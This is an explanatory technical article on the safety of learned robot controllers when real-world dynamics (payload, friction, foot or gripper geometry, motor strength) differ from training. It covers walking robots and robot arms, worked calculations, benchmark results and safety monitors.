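# Safety of learned robot controllers when the physical dynamics differ from training

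## Learned controllers and the dynamics they are trained on

A learned controller, or policy, is a function, usually a neural network, that converts a robot's observations into motor commands. Engineers train the controller rather than writing its rules by hand. Training uses either trial and error in a physics simulator or imitation of recorded human demonstrations. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes training entirely in simulation as a widely used way to obtain controllers for walking and for getting up after a fall. Controllers for robot arms that handle many kinds of object are often trained on demonstrations instead.

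A learned controller suits the dynamics it was trained on, meaning the rule by which the robot's state and commands determine its next state. A dynamics shift is a difference between the dynamics in training and those on the real robot. For example, the real robot may be heavier than the simulated one, stand on a wetter floor, or hold a fuller bottle. Such a shift can make the robot fall or hurt someone. Anyone who deploys the robot, or judges whether it is safe enough to deploy, needs to know which differences matter, how early their effects can be detected, and what the robot can still do in response.

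### One control cycle

The Unitree Go2 is a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, with three motorised joints in each leg. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) run the robot's network 50 times a second, so each cycle lasts 20 milliseconds.

The cycle begins with measurements of the robot's own body. *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026) describes a similar controller, in which encoders supply the angle and speed of every joint and an accelerometer supplies the direction of gravity relative to the trunk, which shows how far the robot leans. A controller that follows speed commands also needs the commanded speed, and many designs feed back the previous action. The network turns these few dozen numbers into twelve target angles, one for each joint. It has to run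 quickly, and Frey and colleagues put typical walking networks below 10 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has.

A target angle moves nothing by itself. A faster motor loop, at 1,000 Hz in Dao and Fern's description, converts it into torque:

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second acts like a damper. *Walk Like Dogs* (2025) sets Kp to 30 and Kd to 0.5 on a simulated Go2. With those values, a target 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) ahead of a resting joint produces 3 newton-metres of torque. If the joint is already moving towards the target at 2 radians per second, the damper subtracts 1 newton-metre, leaving 2. The loop repeats this calculation about twenty times before the network outputs new targets.

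The network sets twelve joint targets and never commands a force. When the robot carries a load on its back, each knee sags below its target until the spring term balances the extra weight. This gives the robot some built-in tolerance, but the same twelve targets produce a different motion on a heavier robot.

Many recent arm controllers trained from demonstrations are vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm commands. In the simulated tests in *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), such networks send an arm seven joint positions and one open-or-close command for the gripper, 15 times a second. Some networks produce a "chunk" of several future actions at once. A chunk of ten steps at 15 Hz would last two thirds of a second. If the arm finishes the chunk before the network uses a new image, a bottle could slip in that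 time without the network responding.

The physics a controller is trained on can also come from demonstrations, which include only the objects people happened to handle. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, trained a low-cost SO-101 arm on 200 recordings in which a person steered the arm to put one of four packages into a box. An engineer can change an object's mass in a simulator, but training this arm with a package twice as heavy would require new recordings.

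### Hidden parameters

Dynamics fit in one line:

next state = f(state, action, θ)

The state contains the positions and velocities of the robot and the things it touches. The action is the controller's output. The hidden parameters, θ, are physical quantities, such as mass or friction, that affect the motion but that no sensor measures directly.

A single observation of joint angles and speeds does not contain θ. If a joint is at rest at 30 degrees, the encoder returns the same angle and speed whether the limb beyond it is light or heavy. Ignoring gravity, a torque of 2 newton-metres applied for one 20-millisecond cycle increases the speed of a limb with a rotational inertia of 0.1 kg·m² by 0.4 radians per second, and that of a limb with twice the inertia by 0.2. The evidence about mass is in how the measurements change after a command, so a controller needs a history to use it. One of the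 humanoid controllers in *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) receives ten steps of past readings for a similar reason. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes the textbook version, a "belief", which is a probability distribution over states that the robot's software updates from past actions and observations. In practice, a compact list of features usually replaces this distribution.

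A history does not fully determine the dynamics. A motor at half strength on the light limb also yields 0.2 radians per second, so this one experiment cannot distinguish a weak motor from a heavy leg. Friction is even harder to infer. While a foot sticks, the ground supplies whatever sideways force is needed to hold it, so a floor that is nearly too slippery looks much like a dry one until the foot slides. For arms, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, whereas a small push can reveal how it responds to force. Such a push carries little risk, but deliberately slipping on a staircase to test its friction would be dangerous.

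### Where the real robot departs from training

Aljalbout and colleagues catalogue the ways in which simulators and real robots differ, and much of the list concerns dynamics. The differences that matter most for falls, drops and collisions are these:

| What differs | How it comes about | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | A parcel or tool adds mass that training lacked | Joints sag below their targets; motions overshoot or undershoot |
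| Centre of mass | The load sits high, forward or to one side | The robot leans, and its balance corrections have the wrong size |
| Ground and grip friction | Wet tile, dust, a smooth package | Feet or objects slip |
| Limb and object geometry | The simulator used simplified shapes; someone replaced a foot or a gripper finger | Contact comes too early, too late or in the wrong place |
| Motor strength | Battery voltage drops under load; motors heat up and wear | The joint cannot deliver the torque that the motion needs |
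| Delay | Motors lag, electronics add latency, messages go missing | Commands fit a state that has already passed; motion turns jerky or unstable |

Several of these physical properties change while the robot works. A robot that passed its tests on a full battery in the morning has weaker legs by the afternoon because the battery has drained.

Some mismatches are a wrong value in θ, such as an inaccurate friction setting. Others involve a mechanism that f lacks, such as play in the gears, a link that bends, or a soft object in a simulator that allows only rigid ones, and no choice of θ can fix these. Training by trial and error in a flawed simulator can make matters worse, since the controller may learn motions that succeed only because of the flaw.

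Aljalbout and colleagues also distinguish the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and the real environment, from the *performance gap*, the difference in a controller's average score between the two environments. The reality gap never closes completely, but it does not have to as long as the controller tolerates the remaining differences.

### Fitting the simulator, or varying it

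In simulation training, many copies of the robot practise at once. Simulated falls damage no hardware, which is much of the appeal. *LIPM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Perceptive Locomotion in Bipedal Robots* (2025) ran 2,048 copies of a two-legged robot in parallel. Each copy receives a random speed command, and a reward function scores how closely it follows the command and subtracts penalties, for example for large torques. A learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation, then adjusts the network to increase the score.

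Engineers have two main ways to prepare a controller trained in simulation for a real robot. One is system identification, which fits the simulator's parameters θ to measurements. Engineers send the same known commands to the real and simulated robots, record both motions, and adjust θ until the recordings agree. This works well for an arm bolted to a table. It is harder for a legged robot, because tiny differences at the start grow within seconds into entirely different walks, and a step-by-step comparison then measures mostly that divergence. Dao and Fern therefore compare the distributions of each joint's angles, speeds and targets over many short walks, regardless of order. In a simulated test with heavy noise, their method recovered six joint parameters with a mean error of about 19%, compared with 86% for step-by-step matching from the same sensors.

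Dao and Fern's hardware test is more instructive because it involves a change that parameter fitting could not capture. They tied a spring across the Go2's right rear leg. The original controller then drifted by more than 2 metres in four-second trials and failed outright when commanded to walk sideways in one direction. Its training had varied the trunk's mass, the motor gains and the floor friction, but a spring resembles none of these. In a simulated version of the problem, fitting joint friction and rotor inertia left the retrained controller far worse than the original. For the real robot, they therefore fitted a small network that adds a correction torque at the affected joint, and retrained the controller in the corrected simulator. This cut the worst drift to about 0.4 metres. The correction needed less than five minutes of recorded walking. The exact size of the gain deserves little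 weight, because they tested one robot with one spring and measured positions by hand. The more important finding is that a simulator can lack the right parameters altogether.

Domain randomisation, the other approach, repeatedly draws new values of θ during training instead of using one best guess, so the controller has to work with all of them. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, trace its popularity to work by Tobin and colleagues in 2017, who varied the look of images, and by Peng and colleagues in 2018, who varied the dynamics. It is now routine. *Walk Like Dogs* draws friction coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5, changes the mass of each link by up to 10%, shifts each link's centre of mass by up to 5 centimetres and pushes the robot every couple of seconds. *PGTT* (2025), on robots that climb stairs, also varies motor gains, friction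 inside the actuators and sensor noise.

A deployer who adds a backpack weighing a quarter of the trunk's mass has already taken the robot outside the first of those ranges. The controller may still work, but its training provides no evidence that it will.

Wider ranges look like the obvious remedy, and they have a price. Frey and colleagues describe the outcome as an average solution, resilient to variation but not tailored to any particular robot or floor. Very wide ranges also slow training and can produce timid motion. (Controllers that estimate θ while they run, and adjust to it, recover some of the loss.)

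Rizvi and Tomar compared fitting a simulator to measurements with randomising its dynamics during training. Their "real robot" was a second simulated pendulum with a hidden mass and length. A controller trained on the wrong initial guess of these values scored −771 on it, where higher is better. Fitting the simulator to data from ten measurement runs raised the score to −344. Training without measurements over the whole plausible range scored −749, even though the range included the true values. Once they had any measurements, adding randomisation around the estimate made the controller worse.

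Randomisation may still be useful on real robots. The pendulum had only two unknowns, and the simulator could represent its true dynamics exactly. Real robots also have play in the gears, latency and contact, and Rizvi and Tomar say broad randomisation may be worthwhile for these. It is therefore sensible to measure what a scale or a test run can measure, starting with the payload, and then randomise the rest. *GS-Playground* (2026) similarly randomises inertia and centre of mass because they are hard to measure accurately.

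### Finishing the task and staying safe

All the scores so far measure how well the robot does its job, not whether it does it safely. Luo and colleagues give the example of an arm that has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle leans on the can. When the arm moves the can, the bottle falls, but the benchmark's goal checker still records a success.

Learned controllers often complete a task while breaking a safety rule, which success rates don't measure. Fan and colleagues scored simulated arms against fixed rules, including limits on contact force, the tilt of a held object and how far the arm may push neighbouring objects. Fifteen tabletop controllers completed more than 90% of their tasks but broke at least one rule in 18 to 28% of their episodes. "Unsafe" is defined broadly enough to include pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 millimetres, which accounted for almost all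 of the unsafe successes in one set of tasks that they examined closely. The simulated scenes contain no people, so these figures provide little evidence about injuries.

The same team's hardware trial, with 40 attempts on the SO-101 arm, shows that a robot can succeed unsafely or fail safely. In four of the 26 successes, the package slipped or dropped too early but still landed in the box. At least eight of the 14 failures (by subtraction) broke neither of the two rules that the team could check on video. An arm that misses the package and closes on air, for example, fails harmlessly. However, a robot that hardly moves will also look very safe. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *SafeManip* by counting violations per opportunity, such as per grasp or per release.

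Judging safety separately from task performance requires a *safe set*, the states that count as safe. For a walking robot, these might be all states with the trunk within 30 degrees of upright and at least half a metre between the robot and the nearest person. A *near-collision* occurs when the clearance falls below a stated margin without contact. If the margin is half a metre, a robot that passes 20 centimetres from a child has had a near-collision, even if it delivers its parcel on time.

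A robot can be inside the safe set and already be bound to leave it, depending on hidden parameters such as friction. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs at least 0.23 metres to stop if the friction coefficient between its feet and the floor is 0.5, and at least 0.57 metres on a wet floor where the coefficient is 0.2. The two robots may report identical joint angles and speeds, but if both start to brake 30 centimetres from the half-metre line, only the one with more grip can stop before crossing it. Frey and colleagues find a substantial gap between what legged robots can do and what anyone can formally guarantee about them, partly because it is hard even to define the safe states when a robot observes only part of its situation.

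Three kinds of component can prevent a poor command from causing an accident. A *runtime monitor* watches the robot as it runs and raises an alarm or triggers an intervention. The monitor in *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) runs at 50 Hz beside the controller of a Unitree G1 humanoid and compares incoming measurements with a model of normal operation. A *safety filter* sits between the controller and the motors and passes, alters or replaces each proposed action to keep the robot in the safe set. The simplest related measures are speed limits, torque limits and virtual fences, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists among standard software protections. A *fallback controller* is separate from the main controller and takes over to bring the robot to a low-risk state, for instance by stopping or sitting down. It has to work on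 the same altered robot, because a sitting motion tuned without a payload may tip a loaded robot over.

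## How walking robots fail when mass, friction or body geometry changes

At each step, a walking robot's body tips over the supporting foot, and the other foot has to land where it can stop the fall. A change in mass, friction or body geometry becomes dangerous when it keeps that foot from stopping the fall.

Engineers describe the right place to land with the *capture point*, the spot on the ground where the robot would have to plant its foot to come to rest. In a simple model that treats the body as one mass moving at constant height,

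capture point = body position + body speed / ω, where ω = √(gravity / body height)

*TACT-ful* (Ly, Dang and colleagues, 2026) plans footsteps this way for a simulated humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground. Its ω is about 3.3 per second, so at a walking speed of 1 metre per second the capture point lies 30 centimetres ahead of the body. Over a step lasting T seconds, the distance between the capture point and the supporting foot grows by a factor of e^(ωT), which is about 4.4 for this robot's 0.45-second steps. An unexpected lean of 1 centimetre at the start of a step therefore grows to more than 4 centimetres by the end.

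Mass does not appear in the formula, so a heavier robot falls no faster than a lighter one of the same height, but its legs have to push harder to stop the fall.

### Added weight

Suppose a four-legged robot picks up 5.6 kilograms and trots, so that two legs at a time share the load. Each supporting leg then carries another 27 newtons. If that force acts 10 centimetres from the knee, the knee motor must supply an extra 2.7 newton-metres, and with a spring gain of 30 the joint settles about 5 degrees below its target. The network can compensate by setting a higher target, but if the load requires more torque than the motor can produce, the leg folds regardless of the target.

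The load would therefore first appear in a log as a widening gap between target and actual knee angles, along with higher torque. An observer would see the body ride lower. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a real two-legged robot carrying 15 kilograms sagged and took irregular steps, and a controller trained with ordinary domain randomisation failed all five trials.

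In *CARO*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) had 100 simulated four-legged robots walk at 0.8 metres per second and, after three seconds, doubled the mass of each torso from 5.6 to 11.2 kilograms. Training had added at most 3 kilograms to the torso. Under a standard controller, forward speed dropped at once, and the average speed error rose from about 0.075 to 0.125 metres per second. The robots also turned when they should have walked straight, with an average error of about 10 degrees per second. In a corridor, a robot turning like this would hit the wall without having fallen.

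The CARO controller has one extra input, an estimate of the residual torque at each joint, which is the torque that a simple model of the robot does not account for. The model assumes a fixed trunk, which is inaccurate but quick to compute, and a new load changes the residual. When the torso mass doubled, the residual torque increased at every knee, especially the rear ones, so the signal contains information about the load's position as well as its size. With this input, the speed error rose only from about 0.08 to 0.09 metres per second.

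Hardware tests gave similar results. Yang and colleagues loaded a DeepRobotics Lite3, a small four-legged robot, in half-kilogram steps until it could no longer finish its walk. The standard controller fell with 6.5 kilograms, while CARO still walked with 8.5. They don't report how many times they tested each weight, so these limits are rough.

### Where the load sits

A load also twists the body unless it is carried at the body's centre. Ten kilograms held 40 centimetres in front of the trunk tips it forward with a moment of about 39 newton-metres. The resulting lean shifts the centre of mass, and this error then grows during every step by the growth factor above.

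Ly and colleagues trained their humanoid for this by pulling on it with a virtual spring, attached at random points near the body or in front of the arms, and rewarding it for yielding a little instead of staying stiff. They then added mass to the simulated robot and tested it on climbing five 20-centimetre steps, with 100 attempts for each load. The last row below comes from a separate test on flat ground.

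| Load | Ground | Success with load training | Success of the comparison controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kg on the pelvis | Stairs | 50% | 38% |
| 20 kg on the pelvis | Stairs | 37% | 35% |
| 10 kg at the wrist | Stairs | 65% | 50% |
| 25 kg on the pelvis | Flat | 47.5% | 60% |

At 20 kilograms the specially trained controller has almost no advantage, and at 25 it does worse. Ly and colleagues attribute this to over-compensation by a controller far outside its training. Their listed settings support that explanation, since the virtual spring pulls with at most about 80 newtons, the weight of 8 kilograms. Even the 15-kilogram test therefore exceeded the forces used in training.

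The wrist result suggests that the position of the load matters, since 10 kilograms there was enough to make the comparison controller fail half the time. However, there was no test with 10 kilograms on the pelvis, so the result does not isolate the effect of position. On flat ground, success rates were similar with 15 kilograms in either place. It is also unclear what the comparison controller was. The main text describes a standard controller with a depth camera, while the appendix describes a copy of the full system trained without variation in trunk mass.

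A hardware trial by Yang and colleagues gives more direct evidence that a load's position matters. They fixed 2.5 kilograms to one side of the Lite3, less than the 3 kilograms covered in training, and ran the test three times with each controller. Under the standard controller, the robot rolled towards the loaded side, stayed tilted and veered off its heading. Training had shifted the centre of mass sideways by at most 3 centimetres. A 2.5-kilogram load 10 centimetres off the midline would move the loaded torso's centre of mass by about that much. The robot was therefore probably at the edge of its training range for position but well within it for weight, so checking the load's weight alone would not have revealed the problem.

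Sagging and leaning give some warning, but other failures can be more sudden. In the first version of their paper on the RAPT monitor, Munn and colleagues describe a humanoid in their laboratory that had a payload distribution missing from its simulator. It made a very fast movement and narrowly avoided hitting itself. The later version omits this incident, and the first gives no weight, speed or clearance, so it is an anecdote and can't show how often such failures happen. The physics is plausible, because a loaded limb lags behind its target and a controller may respond by moving the target further away, which increases the torque. An arm that nearly hits the robot's own trunk could also hit someone standing beside it.

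### Getting up with a load

A fallen humanoid has to lift its whole weight from deeply bent knees, where the ground force acts far from the joint and requires the most torque. Extra mass is therefore a bigger problem when getting up than in level walking. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared its learned recovery controller, FIRM, with an earlier one, HoST, on a simulated 35-kilogram Unitree G1. FIRM's training had varied the payload by only 1 kilogram either way.

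| Payload | FIRM stands up | HoST stands up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 75.6% | 78.4% |
| 12 kg | 72.6% | 61.0% |
| 15 kg | 60.2% | 35.6% |
| 20 kg | 21.2% | 5.0% |

FIRM's drop from 76% to 21% is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' description of its losses as minor. The table does show that the two controllers are about equal at 10 kilograms and that FIRM degrades more slowly above that load. In simulation, FIRM used the robot's arms differently depending on the load, and at 12 kilograms they pressed fully against the ground to lift the body.

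The percentages may not carry over to real robots. In simulation, on flat ground and without these payloads, HoST stood up in 99% of attempts. On a real G1 lying on a mat, it succeeded in only one of ten attempts, because the robot's legs crossed and it lost its balance. FIRM and the manufacturer's fixed routine each succeeded in all ten. The hardware demonstration with a payload used only 2.7 kilograms, much lighter than any payload in the table.

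A robot can still fall after reaching full height. In *UniReLo*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that an upright robot can have its centre of mass too near the edge of its support, its knees at the wrong angle for the slope, or its feet already sliding. They cite earlier experiments in which a humanoid partly rose on grass slopes and snow and then fell again. A monitor that checks only head height would record those attempts as recoveries just before the robot fell.

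### Motors that give out

An overloaded motor can also lose torque abruptly. *Around the World* (2026) describes a 270-gram four-legged robot that its developers released 20 to 30 centimetres above the ground, either tilted, upside down or with a throw. It landed and resumed walking in 24 of 30 trials. In one kind of failure, a motor drew too much current, its protection switched it off, and it stayed off, so the robot collapsed. Other failures involved a loose battery contact and a drive belt that slipped by one tooth, which misaligned a leg.

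In a log of a protective shutdown, the motor current spikes and then drops to zero while the joint moves away from its target. A slipped belt is harder to find. If the encoder is on the motor side of the belt, it still reads a normal angle, and only the robot's crooked gait shows that the leg is out of position.

There is much less hardware evidence on gradual wear than on payload. Designers do allow for wear in simulation. Yang and colleagues, for example, varied motor strength by 20% in either direction, which covers a weakened motor but not one that has shut down.

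### Feet that slip

A foot doesn't slip as long as the sideways force on it stays below the friction coefficient times the downward force. If the leg pushes along the line from the foot to the centre of mass, the ratio of sideways to downward force equals the foot's horizontal distance from the centre of mass divided by the height of the centre of mass. With the centre of mass 90 centimetres above the ground, a foot 27 centimetres ahead of it needs a coefficient of at least 0.3. On an oily floor with a coefficient of 0.1, the feet would have to stay within 9 centimetres of the point directly below the centre of mass.

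Slippery ground is dangerous for a robot that is already moving. At 1 metre per second, the capture point, where the foot has to land to bring the robot to rest, is 30 centimetres ahead, and a foot placed there on the oily floor slides away. A sudden stop increases the danger. Slower walking and shorter steps help because they bring the capture point closer.

When a foot slips, the joints should move faster than usual for the torque applied before the trunk begins to roll or pitch. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) describes a hardware test in which a robot with plastic-wrapped feet walked on oil-coated plastic film laid over foam. The experimenters logged its forward speed, body roll, joint angles and torques, and marked the periods in which it exceeded its limits. The usual spring-and-damper motor loop performed worse than a method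 that computes torques for the whole body together.

*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) offers a fair hardware test of whether training on slippery simulated floors helps. One controller trained with a fixed friction coefficient of 1.0 and the other with values between 0.6 and 1.0. The experimenters alternated the two on a smooth, low-friction surface, ten trials each, so that changes in the surface would affect both equally. Walking forward, the robot fell three times with the first controller and never with the second. Walking backward, it slipped with both. It is plausible that the varied friction helped, but if the controllers had been equally good, all three falls would still have occurred with the same one about a quarter of the time. On a harsher surface, oiled ground, Dai and colleagues' robot failed all five trials despite training with ordinary randomisation.

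Walking robots with wheels have much the same problem. *RAIWAY* (2026) presents a two-legged robot that rolls on large wheels and climbs without cameras. The robot mounted a 16-centimetre wooden step in all 20 trials because the tyre tread could catch on the step's sharp edge. On a granite staircase with lower but rounded steps, the wheels slipped, the robot pitched forward and toppled, and it reached the top in only three of ten attempts. It cleared about 85% of the individual steps, which gives it roughly a one-in-five chance of completing the ten-step flight.

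### Feet that catch

More grip can make a robot less safe, because it may tip over when it would otherwise have slid. A four-legged robot might stand with its feet 15 centimetres either side of its centre and its centre of mass 30 centimetres high. If it cannot step in time, a hard enough sideways push makes it slide when the friction coefficient is below 0.5 (15 divided by 30) and tip over when the coefficient is higher. Tall, narrow humanoids tip at lower friction coefficients.

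Walking robots can also tip over when a foot that should swing or skid forward catches on the floor. The foot stops, the body continues, and the capture point moves away from the only available support. *PPF* (2025) reports both slipping and sticking on one surface, a whiteboard covered with poppy seeds that a real humanoid had to cross at 0.3 metres per second. Some controllers slipped in the middle of the board in all three of their trials, and one trained purely by trial and error failed because its foot stuck. The test was small, and there is generally much less hardware evidence for tipping caused by excess grip than for slipping.

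Ly and colleagues detect a trip in simulation when the horizontal force on the foot exceeds four times the vertical force while the foot is still moving faster than 0.15 metres per second. Floor friction almost never produces such a ratio, so the foot must have struck something, usually the face of a stair. Many real robots have no force sensors in their feet. On those robots, a trip would appear in the logs as a joint that stops abruptly in mid-swing as its torque climbs, followed by forward pitch.

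### Feet in the wrong place

A foot that lands half on a step tilts, and a tilted foot has less grip. Ly and colleagues express the loss as

usable friction ≤ μ × cos(tilt) − sin(tilt)

With a 25-centimetre sole and a friction coefficient of 0.6, a height difference of 5 centimetres under the foot tilts it by 11 degrees and reduces the usable coefficient to 0.39. At 15 centimetres, about the height of an ordinary stair, the usable coefficient falls to zero. These bad landings come with heavy impacts. In simulations, the controller without foothold training had the highest peak forces, at nearly 3.5 times the robot's weight on standard terrain. Logging landing forces could therefore reveal poor foot placement before the first fall.

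Their own method has a related weakness on slopes. It sets the foot down level on tilted ground, so the toe touches first going uphill and the heel touches first going downhill. On slopes steeper than about 15 degrees, this often makes the robot fall.

The robot's own shape can change too. In hardware tests described in *SHOES* (2026), fitting shoes to a legged robot visibly slowed it when its controller had been trained for bare feet. On a slotted surface, however, a bare foot dropped into an opening and trapped the robot. With shoes and further training, the robot crossed the same surface. *Around the World* tested four foot shapes on four surfaces. The robot followed the commanded speed best on every surface with the rounded foot, the only shape represented in training. On rubber, the speed error was almost twice as large with a hexagonal foot. The exact figures are uncertain because each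 combination was run only three times. A speed error is not a fall, but it is an early, easily measured sign that the foot no longer matches its model.

The humanoid in *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) crossed its real test terrains in six of nine trials. It struggled with obstacles higher than 4 centimetres, the greatest unevenness it had encountered in training.

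### Is wide randomisation enough?

Controllers trained with domain randomisation often tolerate changes beyond the range they were trained on. Yang and colleagues' standard controller evidently carried 6 kilograms on the real robot after training with at most 3. In simulation, FIRM usually stood up with ten times its training payload.

This tolerance can end abruptly, however. In a larger simulated test, Yang and colleagues ran 1,024 robots for each combination of five torso weights and five terrains, and counted a run as successful if the robot walked 10 metres in 15 seconds without falling. The standard controller succeeded in 1% of runs at 2.5 times the normal torso mass and in none at three times. CARO, trained over the same ranges, succeeded in 87% and 65% of runs at those two masses. A third controller, which estimates hidden conditions from recent measurements, succeeded in 85% and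 36%. The training ranges cannot explain these differences. The standard controller had neither CARO's torque estimate nor a history of measurements from which to infer the extra mass.

Dai and colleagues' hardware results support this. After they adapted their controller using data from the altered robot, it succeeded in all trials on oil and in 80% of trials with the 15-kilogram load, so the legs had already been strong enough.

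*RAIWAY* shows the drawback of wider training ranges most clearly. It measured the restitution of the robot's tyres as 0.61 (0 means no bounce, 1 a perfect one), but trained only up to 0.3 because higher values made the controller overly cautious. On the real robot, strong rebounds sometimes set off rapid oscillations in the commands and torques, and some of these ended in a fall. The range for the humanoid with the 4-centimetre steps was limited for a different reason. Higher steps would be easy to add in simulation, but its developers worried that the resulting motions could damage the real robot.

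*RAIWAY*'s simulator also modelled only rigid contacts, without rounded granite edges or tread that grips a corner, so training with wider friction ranges would not have reproduced the contact conditions on that staircase.

Anyone deploying such a robot should therefore ask for the training ranges and treat them as provisional operating limits, extending them only after tests on the actual machine. For example, Ly and colleagues' friction range starts at 0.3, which they acknowledge excludes wet and icy floors. The tests also have to combine conditions that will occur together. In simulation, their load-trained humanoid succeeded in more than three quarters of runs with a 15-kilogram load on flat ground, but in only half with the same load on stairs.

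## How robot arms fail when the object, the grip or the arm changes

An arm bolted to a table fails by dropping what it holds, crushing it, putting it in the wrong place or knocking it into something.

### Dropping and crushing

A two-finger gripper holds an object up by friction. If each finger presses inwards with a force N, friction at that finger can carry at most μN, where μ is the friction coefficient. The two fingers together must carry the object's weight, mg, so

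force per finger ≥ mg / (2μ)

A 0.5-kilogram bottle with a friction coefficient of 0.5 needs 4.9 newtons of force from each finger. If condensation halves the friction, or the bottle weighs a kilogram, the required force doubles to 9.8 newtons. Accelerating the original bottle upward at 5 metres per second squared raises the required force to 7.4 newtons, so a bottle held securely in a still gripper can slip out when the arm speeds up.

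Suppose a controller has learned to squeeze every bottle with 6 newtons. Even when holding still, it will drop a bottle heavier than about 0.61 kilograms, or a half-kilogram bottle with a friction coefficient below about 0.41. If a controller can only command the gripper to open or close, like those in Luo and colleagues' tests, the gripper's own settings determine the force.

An object held away from its centre of mass can also rotate in the grip. If the fingers hold the half-kilogram bottle 3 centimetres from its centre of mass, gravity applies a torque of about 0.15 newton-metres. Two flat finger pads with a radius of 1 centimetre, each pressing with 6 newtons, can resist only about 0.04 newton-metres. The bottle swings down and may spill while the fingers still hold it.

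Squeezing harder helps only until the object buckles. If the bottle buckles at 12 newtons, the gripper can hold it with any force from 4.9 newtons up to that limit. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, however, holding the bottle takes 12.3 newtons, which would crush it. The robot then has to support the bottle from below or not pick it up.

Some recent experiments count both slipping and damage as failures, including *VisForce* (2026), in which a robot hand lifted an egg and a tube of toothpaste. In *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026), the controller generates 32 candidate actions, each with a predicted grip force, and executes the one closest to a target force for the task. For one soda can, the chosen action had a predicted force of 4.45 newtons. Selecting actions this way raised the success rate in all four tasks tested, most of all in berry picking. However, a fixed target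 force is suited to a particular object, and a full can looks the same as an empty one even though it may need a different grip force.

*PiHand* (2026) varied friction and mass one at a time for simulated hands grasping objects not seen in training. Changing friction affected three training methods about equally. At four times the normal mass, the same methods lost 12%, 53% and 67% of their original success rates. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because it comes from a single random seed. The experiments measured successful grasps, not damage.

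### Arms that sag or overshoot

An arm can grip an object firmly and still carry it to the wrong place. Many arms follow position targets through a software spring. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT*, set the stiffness of this spring to 400 newtons per metre at the hand of a Franka FR3, a seven-jointed research arm. A 2.5-kilogram dumbbell weighs 24.5 newtons, so without any compensation the hand hangs about 6 centimetres below its target. A controller trained on demonstrations with this dumbbell has to learn to aim about 6 centimetres above the intended position. With a 5-kilogram dumbbell the hand sags by about 12 centimetres, and the learned correction covers only half of that. If the dumbbell slips out of the fingers, the hand jumps too high because the spring is still pulling upwards.

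The team tested three controllers on the real arm, with 25 attempts at picking up and placing each dumbbell:

| Controller | Dumbbells in the demonstrations | Success at 2.5 kg | Success at 5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.5 kg | 18 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Imitation only | 2.5 kg and 5 kg | 9 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Imitation with load compensation | 2.5 kg | 22 of 25 | 21 of 25 |

The success rate on the lighter weight surprisingly halved when the demonstrations included both weights (second row). A plausible reason is that the controller must aim differently for each weight but receives only two successive observations, which contain little evidence of weight. The compensated version estimates the extra load from the joint torques and adds the missing upward force, so the imitation network does not have to know the weight. The results count only completed placements, so a dumbbell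 that never left the table and one that fell from a height both count as failures.

Training over a range of masses can work better in simulation, where a controller gets far more practice. *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) trained humanoids to carry boxes, bins, balls and barrels with masses from a third to three times normal. In simulated tests within the training distribution, success fell only from 99% with loads under 1 kilogram to 91% with loads of 4 to 5 kilograms. Outside that distribution, success fell from 77% to about 65%.

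Changes in the arm itself can also cause failures. *APEX* (2026) replayed one expert's motion for inserting a peg while increasing the friction in a simulated arm's joints. Success fell from 20% to 7%, and the tracking error grew from 20.6 to 26.4 milliradians. The replay involved no learned decisions, so the drop in success came from the arm alone. An extra 5.8 milliradians of error at the shoulder would move a hand 70 centimetres away by about 4 millimetres, enough to miss a tight hole.

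*Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) transferred a controller from simulation to a physical KUKA arm, which completed 79% of 120 attempts across six tasks. Mechanical differences between the real and simulated grippers made the motion unstable and corrupted the measurements that the controller used for its next action. Joint friction and delay also differed from the simulation, so the success rate does not isolate the gripper's effect.

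### Pressing too hard

When a hand aims for a point behind a solid surface, its position error turns into force:

contact force = stiffness × distance of the target behind the surface

An arm with a stiffness of 400 newtons per metre presses on a table with 4 newtons if it aims 1 centimetre too low. An arm fifty times stiffer presses with 200 newtons. A shifted camera or a badly calibrated joint can cause such an error even when the object is as expected. In *PAC-ACT*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that in precise contact work an error of a few millimetres can either miss the contact or exceed the safe force. They took a controller trained by imitation and trained it further by trial and error in simulation, which cut the share of force readings above 60 newtons by a factor of 46 in a contour task. Much of the excess force therefore came from the controller rather than the task.

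Studies set different limits on how much force is too much. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) stops a simulated trial when the force at the wrist exceeds 30 newtons three times in a row, a rule that ignores sensor noise but also misses a single short blow. Fan and colleagues allow 200 newtons, based on a technical specification for contact between people and robots. Even with this higher limit, between 38% and 56% of the successful runs in their simulated kitchens broke at least one of their safety rules, which cover more than force. They did not alter the dynamics in those tests.

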